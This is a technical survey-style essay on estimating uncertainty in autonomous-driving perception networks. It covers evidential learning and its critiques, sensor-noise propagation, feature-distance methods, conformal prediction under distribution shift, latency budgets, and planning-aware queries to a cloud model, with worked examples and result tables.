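An evidential network predicts a distribution over probabilities, but its training data contain only labels. A label shows that an image was a car, but not that the probability of a car was 0.8 or how well that probability could be known. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the losses proposed for such networks do not reward them for representing model uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty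 Quantification* (2023) argues that no loss seems to do so, and that model uncertainty needs a prior assumption, which then influences the result.

In practice, engineers add a penalty on evidence. Jürgens and colleagues describe the effect as an uncertainty budget, because the penalty's weight, λ, sets the total uncertainty over the training data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) derives the exact output that minimises the loss with a penalty. If the penalty measures the distance from a distribution with no evidence, and the loss is the logarithmic average above, the best evidence for a class with true probability p_k is

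e_k = p_k / λ

The total evidence is then 1/λ for every training image. With λ = 0.025, a sufficiently flexible network would assign 40 units of evidence to an image whether the training set contained ten similar images or ten thousand.

The effect of those 40 units depends on the number of classes. The table shows the resulting uncertainty and the highest expected probability for a clear image.

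| Classes | Model uncertainty u | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (vehicle or background) | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 19 (Cityscapes) | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 43 (German traffic signs) | 0.52 | 0.49 |

A penalty that works for two classes can therefore make a network with 43 classes assign far too much uncertainty to clear images. A smaller λ can correct this. The exact figures do not apply to the version by Sensoy and colleagues, which penalises only misleading evidence.

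The proof about penalties shows only that for any data, some value of λ gives the wrong uncertainty, so other values could still work. Jürgens and colleagues tested this by training ordinary networks on 100 freshly drawn training sets and using the spread of their predictions as a reference. The evidential uncertainties differed substantially from this reference at every λ they tried, from 0 to 0.5. But they tested only one simple problem with a single input variable, so agreement might be better on other problems.

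Defenders of evidential methods can reply that many uses need only a ranking by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept this, and suggest it is probably why these methods do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues offer the other main reply, which reinterprets the methods' output.

Other methods keep the evidence but do not rely on it for their guarantees. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) gives each sensor its own evidential output, and a missing sensor contributes no evidence. A conformal step then uses held-out data to set the coverage separately for each combination of working sensors. This avoids relying on the exact amount of evidence, but it does not refute the proofs.

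The criticism explains some of the conflicting results better than others. It fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that evidential networks detected unknown objects reliably only after training on examples of them. Those examples determine the evidence for inputs outside the ordinary training data, which the ordinary loss leaves undetermined.

The number of classes may help explain why calibration was good in Yu's two-class maps and poor in the SAM2 study, which had 19 classes. It may also have contributed to the failure on 43 classes of traffic sign in Henne's benchmark. However, having many classes does not always prevent a method from ranking errors well, since evidential methods ranked errors best on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues.

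The proofs leave the ranking undetermined, so they do not imply that evidential learning would flag so few errors in the SAM2 study. To find out whether the task matters, researchers would have to use the same loss and the same example objects on several tasks, and tune the penalty for each number of classes.

### Choosing a method from the application's requirements

If the task is a poor guide to the right method, engineers can start from how the vehicle will use the uncertainty estimate. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) proposes a framework for this, with five steps that lead from a general demand, through acceptance criteria and the choice of a method, to planning and running the tests.

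Some demands are precise, such as that a medical system should segment a scan only if it is 99.5 per cent certain. Others are vague, such as that a vehicle's uncertainty estimates should "contribute to defensive driving". The engineer turns such demands into requirements for the quality of the estimates, their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and technical matters such as compatibility with an existing system. The tests then check whether the chosen method meets these requirements and whether it has systematic weaknesses.

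Two applications of the same depth network may need different uncertainty estimation methods. To combine camera and laser distances, an engineer would test whether the uncertainty is calibrated in metres at every range. To decide when to hand over to a human, it would be enough to rank predictions well by uncertainty and set a suitable threshold. But a sign classifier and a detector may need the same method if both have to reject their least certain predictions within a few milliseconds.

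Testing a strict requirement takes a lot of data. Sicking and colleagues give another example, a factory inspection system that must let through fewer than 1 defective product in 10,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent cases with no errors. Neighbouring pixels and successive video frames do not count as independent, so a driving dataset with millions of labelled pixels may still be too small.

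Sicking and colleagues consider that a network's ability to estimate its own reliability depends less on the task than its architecture does. An engineer using their framework still needs evidence of how each method performs under a given requirement. The main comparisons offer no such evidence for sub-ensembles on traffic signs or test-time augmentation on detection, so the engineer would have to run those tests first.

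## Methods proposed for every task, and whether a vehicle needs one

Testing several uncertainty methods on each driving task takes a lot of work, and a single method that suited every task would avoid most of it. Researchers have proposed several candidates. One starts from camera noise, another measures how familiar an image is to the network, and conformal prediction uses the network's errors on held-out data.

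### Passing sensor noise through the network

A camera's data sheet often lists its pixel noise, but most uncertainty methods do not use this information. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza, 2019) presents a method based on it that works on an already trained network and does not depend on the task.

The framework replaces every number inside the network with a bell curve, described by its mean and variance. It starts with each pixel's value and the camera's noise variance, then calculates the mean and variance after each layer. Suppose a unit multiplies one pixel by 0.5 and another by −1 and adds the results. If each pixel has a noise variance of 2, the sum has a variance of 0.5² × 2 + (−1)² × 2 = 2.5. Many networks then replace negative values with zero. If the sum has a mean of 0, this step raises the mean to 0.63 and lowers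 the variance to 0.85. The variance at the last layer is the estimate of data uncertainty.

The framework estimates model uncertainty with dropout, repeating the calculation with different units switched off. As in a deep ensemble, the total variance is the average of the runs' variances plus the variance between their means. If the network was trained without dropout, the engineer tries 20 dropout rates on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest NLL.

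Loquercio and colleagues compared the framework with dropout alone, sensor noise alone and Kendall and Gal's variance head. The tasks were steering from Udacity images, predicting how an object in a video will move next, and recognizing objects in CIFAR-10 photographs. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Steering, RMSE | Steering, NLL | Object motion, NLL | Object recognition, NLL |
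|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone, 20 runs | 0.09 | −0.72 | 6.96 | 4.79 |
| Sensor noise alone | 0.10 | −0.89 | 5.74 | 15.2 |
| Variance head | 0.11 | −1.1 | 5.28 | did not converge |
| Sensor noise and dropout | 0.09 | −1.0 | 4.07 | 2.65 |

Loquercio and colleagues found that dropout steered more precisely than the variance head, because it averages predictions from 20 dropout runs of one network, but estimated uncertainty worse. They did not test a deep ensemble of separately trained networks.

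The full framework had the best NLL and the highest accuracy on object motion and object recognition. On steering, the variance head had a slightly better NLL than the framework, although the paper concludes that the framework outperformed earlier methods on every task. The ranking of the other methods changed from task to task. Sensor noise alone beat dropout alone on steering and object motion, but its NLL was three times as high as dropout's on object recognition.

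In a fourth test, a network corrected the flight model of a simulated drone for effects such as air drag. The drone ignored the correction whenever the network's uncertainty was more than five times its average on held-out data. This reduced the tracking error from 0.086 to 0.084 on a circular path and from 0.255 to 0.234 on a figure of eight. This was the only one of the four tests in which the uncertainty changed what a machine did.

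The framework needs a good estimate of the noise. In another steering test, Loquercio and colleagues assumed a noise variance of 0.01 but added more noise than that to the images. When the true variance was 0.05, the framework did worse than either dropout or sensor noise alone. At 0.1, it did better than the other methods, although all of them did poorly.

It also treats the noise in different pixels as independent, which suits electronic noise better than glare or a dirty lens. If each of 100 pixels has an independent error with a variance of 2, their average has a variance of only 0.02. If a smear of mud gives all 100 the same error, the variance of the average is still 2.

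Some data uncertainty comes from sources other than the sensor. At a fork with two good steering angles, the plain network predicts 0 degrees. Slight pixel noise hardly changes that prediction, and the dropout runs give the same result, so the framework would probably report low uncertainty where a variance head reports high uncertainty.

### Distances between features

The last layers of a network work with features, which are numbers that summarise the image. Features from images of the same class tend to form a cluster, so the distance from a new image's features to the nearest cluster can measure model uncertainty. This takes only one run of the network.

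Suppose a network has a single feature that averages about 10 for cars and 2 for pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. An unknown object has a value of 20. Softmax would typically classify it as a car with very high confidence, because 20 is further from the pedestrian average than 10 is. But the object lies ten standard deviations from the car average, the nearer of the two, so a distance measure would flag it.

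Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a bell curve to the features of each class and treats a low total density as high model uncertainty. It uses softmax entropy for data uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) applied DDU to the pixels of an image and described its main difficulty, feature collapse, which happens because a network keeps only the information it needs for its task. If the network recognises cars by their wheels, a wheeled bin may get the same features as a car, and no distance measure could then tell them apart.

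Several methods therefore restrict how the network can change distances:

a ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two images, f(x) and f(x′) are their features, and a and b are positive constants. The lower limit keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. Engineers usually limit how much each layer can stretch its input. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) describes this as the common basis of these methods.

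Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether such distances also reveal errors when conditions change. They trained segmentation networks on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested them on artificially corrupted ones. They also trained networks on midday scenes from the CARLA simulator and tested them as the sun set and rain increased. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong pixel labels from right ones, averaged over five repetitions.

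| Method | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA at dusk and in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU and MIR both estimate uncertainty from the density of the features. MIR prevents feature collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input from its features. Both did much worse than ordinary softmax, and DDU was worse than chance in CARLA. SNGP, which did better, replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Its uncertainty therefore comes from the predictions rather than from the features alone. In CARLA, SNGP was level with softmax or very slightly behind, although Postels and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed softmax.

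The weak results are consistent with a proof by Paplhám and colleagues that the ideal score for detecting unknown inputs does not depend on the network's predictions. Postels and colleagues note that methods of this kind had detected unfamiliar inputs well, so their failure here is specific to finding errors.

Distances between images are also hard to define. A slight change in daylight alters every pixel of a street scene, but a tyre on the road alters only a few. Postels and colleagues suspect that this is why stricter limits on the features did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates.

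Their comparison has no depth task, so it is unclear how these methods would rank distance errors under shift. DDU would need changes because it uses a cluster for each class, and distances do not form classes. A network can also predict wrong distances for a familiar-looking image, as in the earlier example of a camera moved to a van roof, and a feature distance might then give no warning.

### A threshold with a guarantee

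Conformal prediction does not depend on how a network works or why it is uncertain. An engineer chooses a score that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the error in metres, and calculates it on labelled data that the network was not trained on.

Suppose there are 999 held-out cases and the target is 90 per cent. The engineer sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. A new case then arrives, which makes 1,000 cases in total. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, so the probability is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. (This assumes no ties, which could only raise the probability.)

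The general rule, as in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026), is to take the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of held-out cases, α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule fails if k is larger than n. *Sharp First-Hit Identification from Finite Depth Samples* (2026) gives the example of a test with five scenes, where a 90 per cent guarantee would need the sixth of five scores. At least nine cases are necessary for 90 per cent, and at least 99 for 99 per cent.

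The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. It makes no assumption about the network, so even a poor network gets valid intervals, although they may be too wide to be useful.

For a predicted number ŷ, the simplest score is the absolute error, which gives the interval ŷ ± q, where q is the threshold. This interval has the same width for every image. Dividing each error by an uncertainty estimate σ(x) gives

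interval = ŷ ± q σ(x)

If q is 1.8, a distance of 22 m with an estimated standard deviation of 1 m has an interval of 20.2 to 23.8 m. With a standard deviation of 3 m, the interval is 16.6 to 27.4 m.

An ensemble, dropout or a variance head can supply σ. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), which applies the procedure to a 3D scanner, points out that the calibration steps are the same for all three. If a method's standard deviations are all 100 times too small, q becomes 100 times larger.

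Multiplying by q corrects the size of the uncertainties but not their order. If dropout assigns a higher uncertainty to an easy pixel than to a hard one, the easy pixel still gets the wider interval. Conformal prediction can therefore be applied to any uncertainty method, but the choice of method still matters.

### What the guarantee gives on each task

The same ranking argument applies to all five driving tasks, but the engineer has to design a different score for each.

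| Task | Result of conformal prediction | Decision for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A range of angles | Whether the range can split in two at a fork |
| Traffic signs | A set of labels | How to score the labels, and how to treat signs outside the list |
| Segmentation | A set of labels for each pixel, or a rule for rejecting pixels | Whether the target applies to pixels, classes or whole images |
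| Depth | A range of distances for each pixel | Whether to score errors in metres or as percentages |
| Detection | Margins around each box and a set of labels | How to combine the four edges, and what to do about missed objects |

At a fork where the good steering angles are −20 and +20 degrees, a model might predict 0. If the score is the error around that prediction, any range that covers the drivers' choices must extend at least from −20 to +20 degrees, which includes driving straight ahead between the two roads. If the score is the negative log-likelihood of a well-fitted mixture density network, the result is two short ranges near −20 and +20. Both scores satisfy the coverage guarantee, but only the ranges from the mixture are useful for steering.

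For labels, a common score adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on KITTI object labels with a 99 per cent coverage target. The resulting sets contained 3.46 labels on average, even though the classifier was right more than 99 per cent of the time. A version of the score that penalises long sets reduced the average to 1.77 with almost the same coverage. A sign classifier would face the same choice between the two scores. If a sign is not on the classifier's list, no set of known labels can contain the right answer.

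For depth, a threshold on errors in metres might give every car a margin of 3 m, whether it is 5 m or 50 m away. A threshold of 10 per cent of the distance would give the nearer car a margin of 0.5 m and the farther one 5 m.

Depth estimation and segmentation also require a choice between treating each pixel or each image as one case. Neighbouring pixels have correlated errors, and a guarantee over all pixels can hold even if most intervals in some images miss the true value. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) measured this on 13 scenes reconstructed from photographs. Without correction, an ensemble's intervals covered only 30.5 per cent of pixels. Ordinary conformal prediction raised this to 89.9 per cent, close to the 90 per cent target, but coverage was still below target in about 40 per cent of views. Treating each view as one case brought 92 per cent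 of views up to the target. This requires more labelled images, because each image then counts as only one case, however many pixels it has.

For detection, Ries and colleagues set a threshold for each edge of a box. If each edge may be wrong 10 per cent of the time, up to 40 per cent of boxes could have at least one wrong edge, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60 per cent. They compared margins of fixed width with margins scaled by a variance head. A box counts as covered if the enlarged box contains the true one, and the IoU is measured between these two boxes.

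| Dataset | Covered, fixed | Covered, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

The variance head made the boxes fit more closely on all three datasets. It lowered coverage by 2 or 3 percentage points, but coverage stayed well above 60 per cent. A stricter target makes the boxes looser. In a version for KITTI that also predicts a set of labels, halving the permitted error for each edge raised coverage from 76 to 88 per cent but lowered the IoU of the scaled boxes from 76.7 to 70.2 per cent.

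How well a method works depends on the network as well as the uncertainty score. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* applied one procedure to three segmentation networks on street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. The procedure fine-tunes each network with evidential learning and rejects pixels whose data or model uncertainty exceeds a threshold for the predicted class. With a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the error rate on accepted path pixels was about 1 per cent for DINOv2 but about 35 per cent for SegFormer. The paper attributes SegFormer's result to uncertainty scores that did not reveal its errors on the path. The procedure sets its thresholds directly from the observed error rate, so it lacks the simple ranking guarantee described above.

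### When conditions change

The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over conditions like those in the held-out data. Suppose a depth interval of ±2 m covers 95 per cent of cases in clear weather and 45 per cent in fog. If 10 per cent of the held-out cases are foggy, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent, which meets the target even though the interval misses more than half of the foggy cases. In a month when half the cases are foggy, overall coverage falls to 70 per cent, although the network and its coverage in each condition are unchanged.

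*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* provides evidence of this problem from a test with 26 kinds of data.

In this 2025 paper, standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some mixtures of the 26 kinds. Setting the threshold for the worst case met the target everywhere but made the prediction sets much larger than necessary.

Engineers can correct for a known change by weighting the held-out scores. In the fog example, each foggy case would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clear case 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. For gradual changes, engineers can give recent scores more weight, but the guarantee is then only approximate. Neither correction helps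 with snow if the held-out data contain no snow.

A change in conditions can also make intervals too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicts the paths of road users in nuScenes. Thresholds set on traffic below 5 m/s covered 99.8 per cent of paths at higher speeds, against a target of 90 per cent, because fast vehicles follow straighter and more predictable paths. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is robust. But thresholds set on fast traffic would probably be too tight for slow traffic, a case the test did not include.

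*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses such differences by using nuPlan driving data to set separate thresholds for scenarios such as intersections and roundabouts. This helps only if the car recognises the scenario and the held-out data include enough examples of it.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) says that the guarantees "collapse" after a shift. It uses robust conformal prediction, which allows for a limited difference between the held-out data and the conditions in use. An engineer has to decide how large a difference to allow, and allowing a larger one makes the car more cautious.

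The CODA result of Ries and colleagues only partly tests the guarantee under shift. Their detector was trained on BDD100K, but they appear to have set the thresholds on images from CODA itself. A car entering a new city would have to use its old thresholds until someone had labelled images from there.

### What a shared method would offer

The best argument for using one method on every task is that the planner has to combine the results. Aravantinos and Schlicht note in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that robots pass probabilities along the whole chain from sensing to action, so each part needs to output a distribution. If a 10 per cent risk from the detector means something different from a 10 per cent risk from the depth network, the planner cannot compare them.

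However, using the same method does not guarantee a common scale. In Gustafsson's study, more dropout runs improved calibration on segmentation but worsened it on depth completion. Different methods can share a scale if engineers calibrate each one to the same target, for example with conformal prediction.

If five tasks share a 90 per cent guarantee, the guarantee that all five are right together is only 50 per cent, because the permitted error rates of 10 per cent add up. To guarantee 90 per cent for all five together, each task needs a target of 98 per cent, which makes its intervals wider.

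A shared method might also simplify the safety case, the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe enough, because engineers would have to explain and defend only one technique. But Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that safety depends on specific faults, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car or getting a vehicle's heading wrong by more than a set number of degrees. A fault is either present or absent, so the exact uncertainty value matters less than how many faults an uncertainty threshold catches. Engineers would have to measure this separately for each type of fault, even with one method.

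Relying on one method for every task is also risky. Aravantinos and Schlicht mention that redundancy reduces failures only if the redundant parts fail independently. If every task uses dropout and dropout becomes overconfident in heavy rain, every task's warnings could fail at once.

The third advantage, that engineers would write and maintain one implementation, is only partial. Every task could share the code for running a network several times, but that is probably the easiest part to write. Detection also needs rules for matching boxes, segmentation needs rules for grouping pixels, and steering may need a different formula at forks.

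### Five tasks in 100 milliseconds

Tasks have different time budgets, which is the clearest argument against a single method. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car whose laser scanner completes a scan every 100 milliseconds.

Suppose each of the five tasks uses a network that takes 20 ms to run. Running the five networks in sequence takes 5 × 20 = 100 ms, which is all the available time. With an ensemble of five networks for each task, the total is 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 ms. At 48 km/h, the car travels 6.7 m in 500 ms, compared with 1.3 m in 100 ms.

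Five processors could run the ensemble members in parallel and finish in 100 ms, but they would need more power, space and money. Sub-ensembles would save part of the time by repeating only the last layers. If those layers take 2 of the 20 ms, a trunk with five heads takes 18 + 5 × 2 = 28 ms per task, or 140 ms in total. Spreading the ensemble over successive frames, as Meding and colleagues did for traffic signs, would bring the total back to 100 ms. This is easier for a sign, whose label stays the same from frame to frame, than for a steering angle or a distance, which changes as the car moves.

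Real networks also differ greatly in size. Grewal's ensemble of five small steering networks took 2.5 ms per image, while a single run of the SAM2 segmentation network took 59 ms in the study by Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich. The two studies used different hardware and image sizes, but the gap is large enough that a car might have ample time for a full steering ensemble but only enough for one run of its segmentation network. Requiring the same method for both tasks would mean either giving up the better steering alarms or delaying the segmentation.

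Loquercio's framework has the same problem as ensembles. With 20 runs, it processed about ten steering images per second, so steering alone would take the full 100 ms. Conformal prediction adds almost no time, but the car still has to run the method that supplies the score.

### Uncertainty that changes the plan

A car can also save time by resolving only the uncertainty that affects its next move. A detector's classification of an object in a distant car park may be very uncertain, but the planned path is the same whatever the object is. By contrast, a cone 20 cm further into the lane may block the car, so uncertainty about its position is worth resolving.

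Chen and colleagues measure this difference with the expected planning gain. Their car plans a path that treats uncertain objects cautiously and calculates its cost J, which rises with deviations from the intended route and with large or abrupt control movements. The software then draws plausible versions of the scene from the uncertainty estimates, plans again for each version and averages the relative saving:

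EPG = average of (J_cautious − J_resolved) / J_cautious

Suppose the cautious plan has a planning cost of 100. In four of ten plausible scenes there is room to pass, and the cost falls by 30% to 70. In the other six it stays at 100. The expected planning gain, as a fraction of the original cost, is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. For the object in the car park, the cost is 100 in every plausible scene, so the gain is zero however uncertain the detection is.

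The car uses this figure to decide when to query a large vision-language model in the cloud. It sends a request only if the expected gain outweighs the cost and delay, and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

On a simulated route of about 110 m with four unknown objects, the car sent two requests to the cloud, while a car that sent one every 5 seconds sent four. The first car finished in 22.4 seconds on average, compared with 24.1 seconds for the fixed-interval car and 25.9 seconds for a car without the cloud. Lengthening the interval to 5.5 seconds reduced the fixed-interval car's time to 23.5 seconds, so part of the first car's advantage over it came from an unlucky choice of interval.

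The benefit also depended on the scene. In slower tests with 30 runs per setting, the new rule took slightly longer than fixed intervals when there was one unknown object (44.9 against 44.0 seconds) and less time when there were two (45.4 against 47.6). In a scene with a moving unknown vehicle, it cut the time from 23.4 to 17.3 seconds because the car requested help in time to overtake. All these results come from the CARLA simulator.

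Chen's system uses two uncertainty methods within object detection alone. It identifies possible unknown objects by their low confidence and marks them as candidates for a request. It also uses a variance head for the position and size of each box, and this variance determines how much space the planner leaves around the object.

The planning gain cannot make up for poor uncertainty estimates, because the plausible scenes come from those estimates. On KITTI, the variance head's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the actual position error, so it was informative but far from exact. The confidence threshold flagged only 61 per cent of unknown objects in the test set. If the detector overlooks a dark tyre on the road, none of the plausible scenes contains the tyre, and the expected gain from asking about it is zero.
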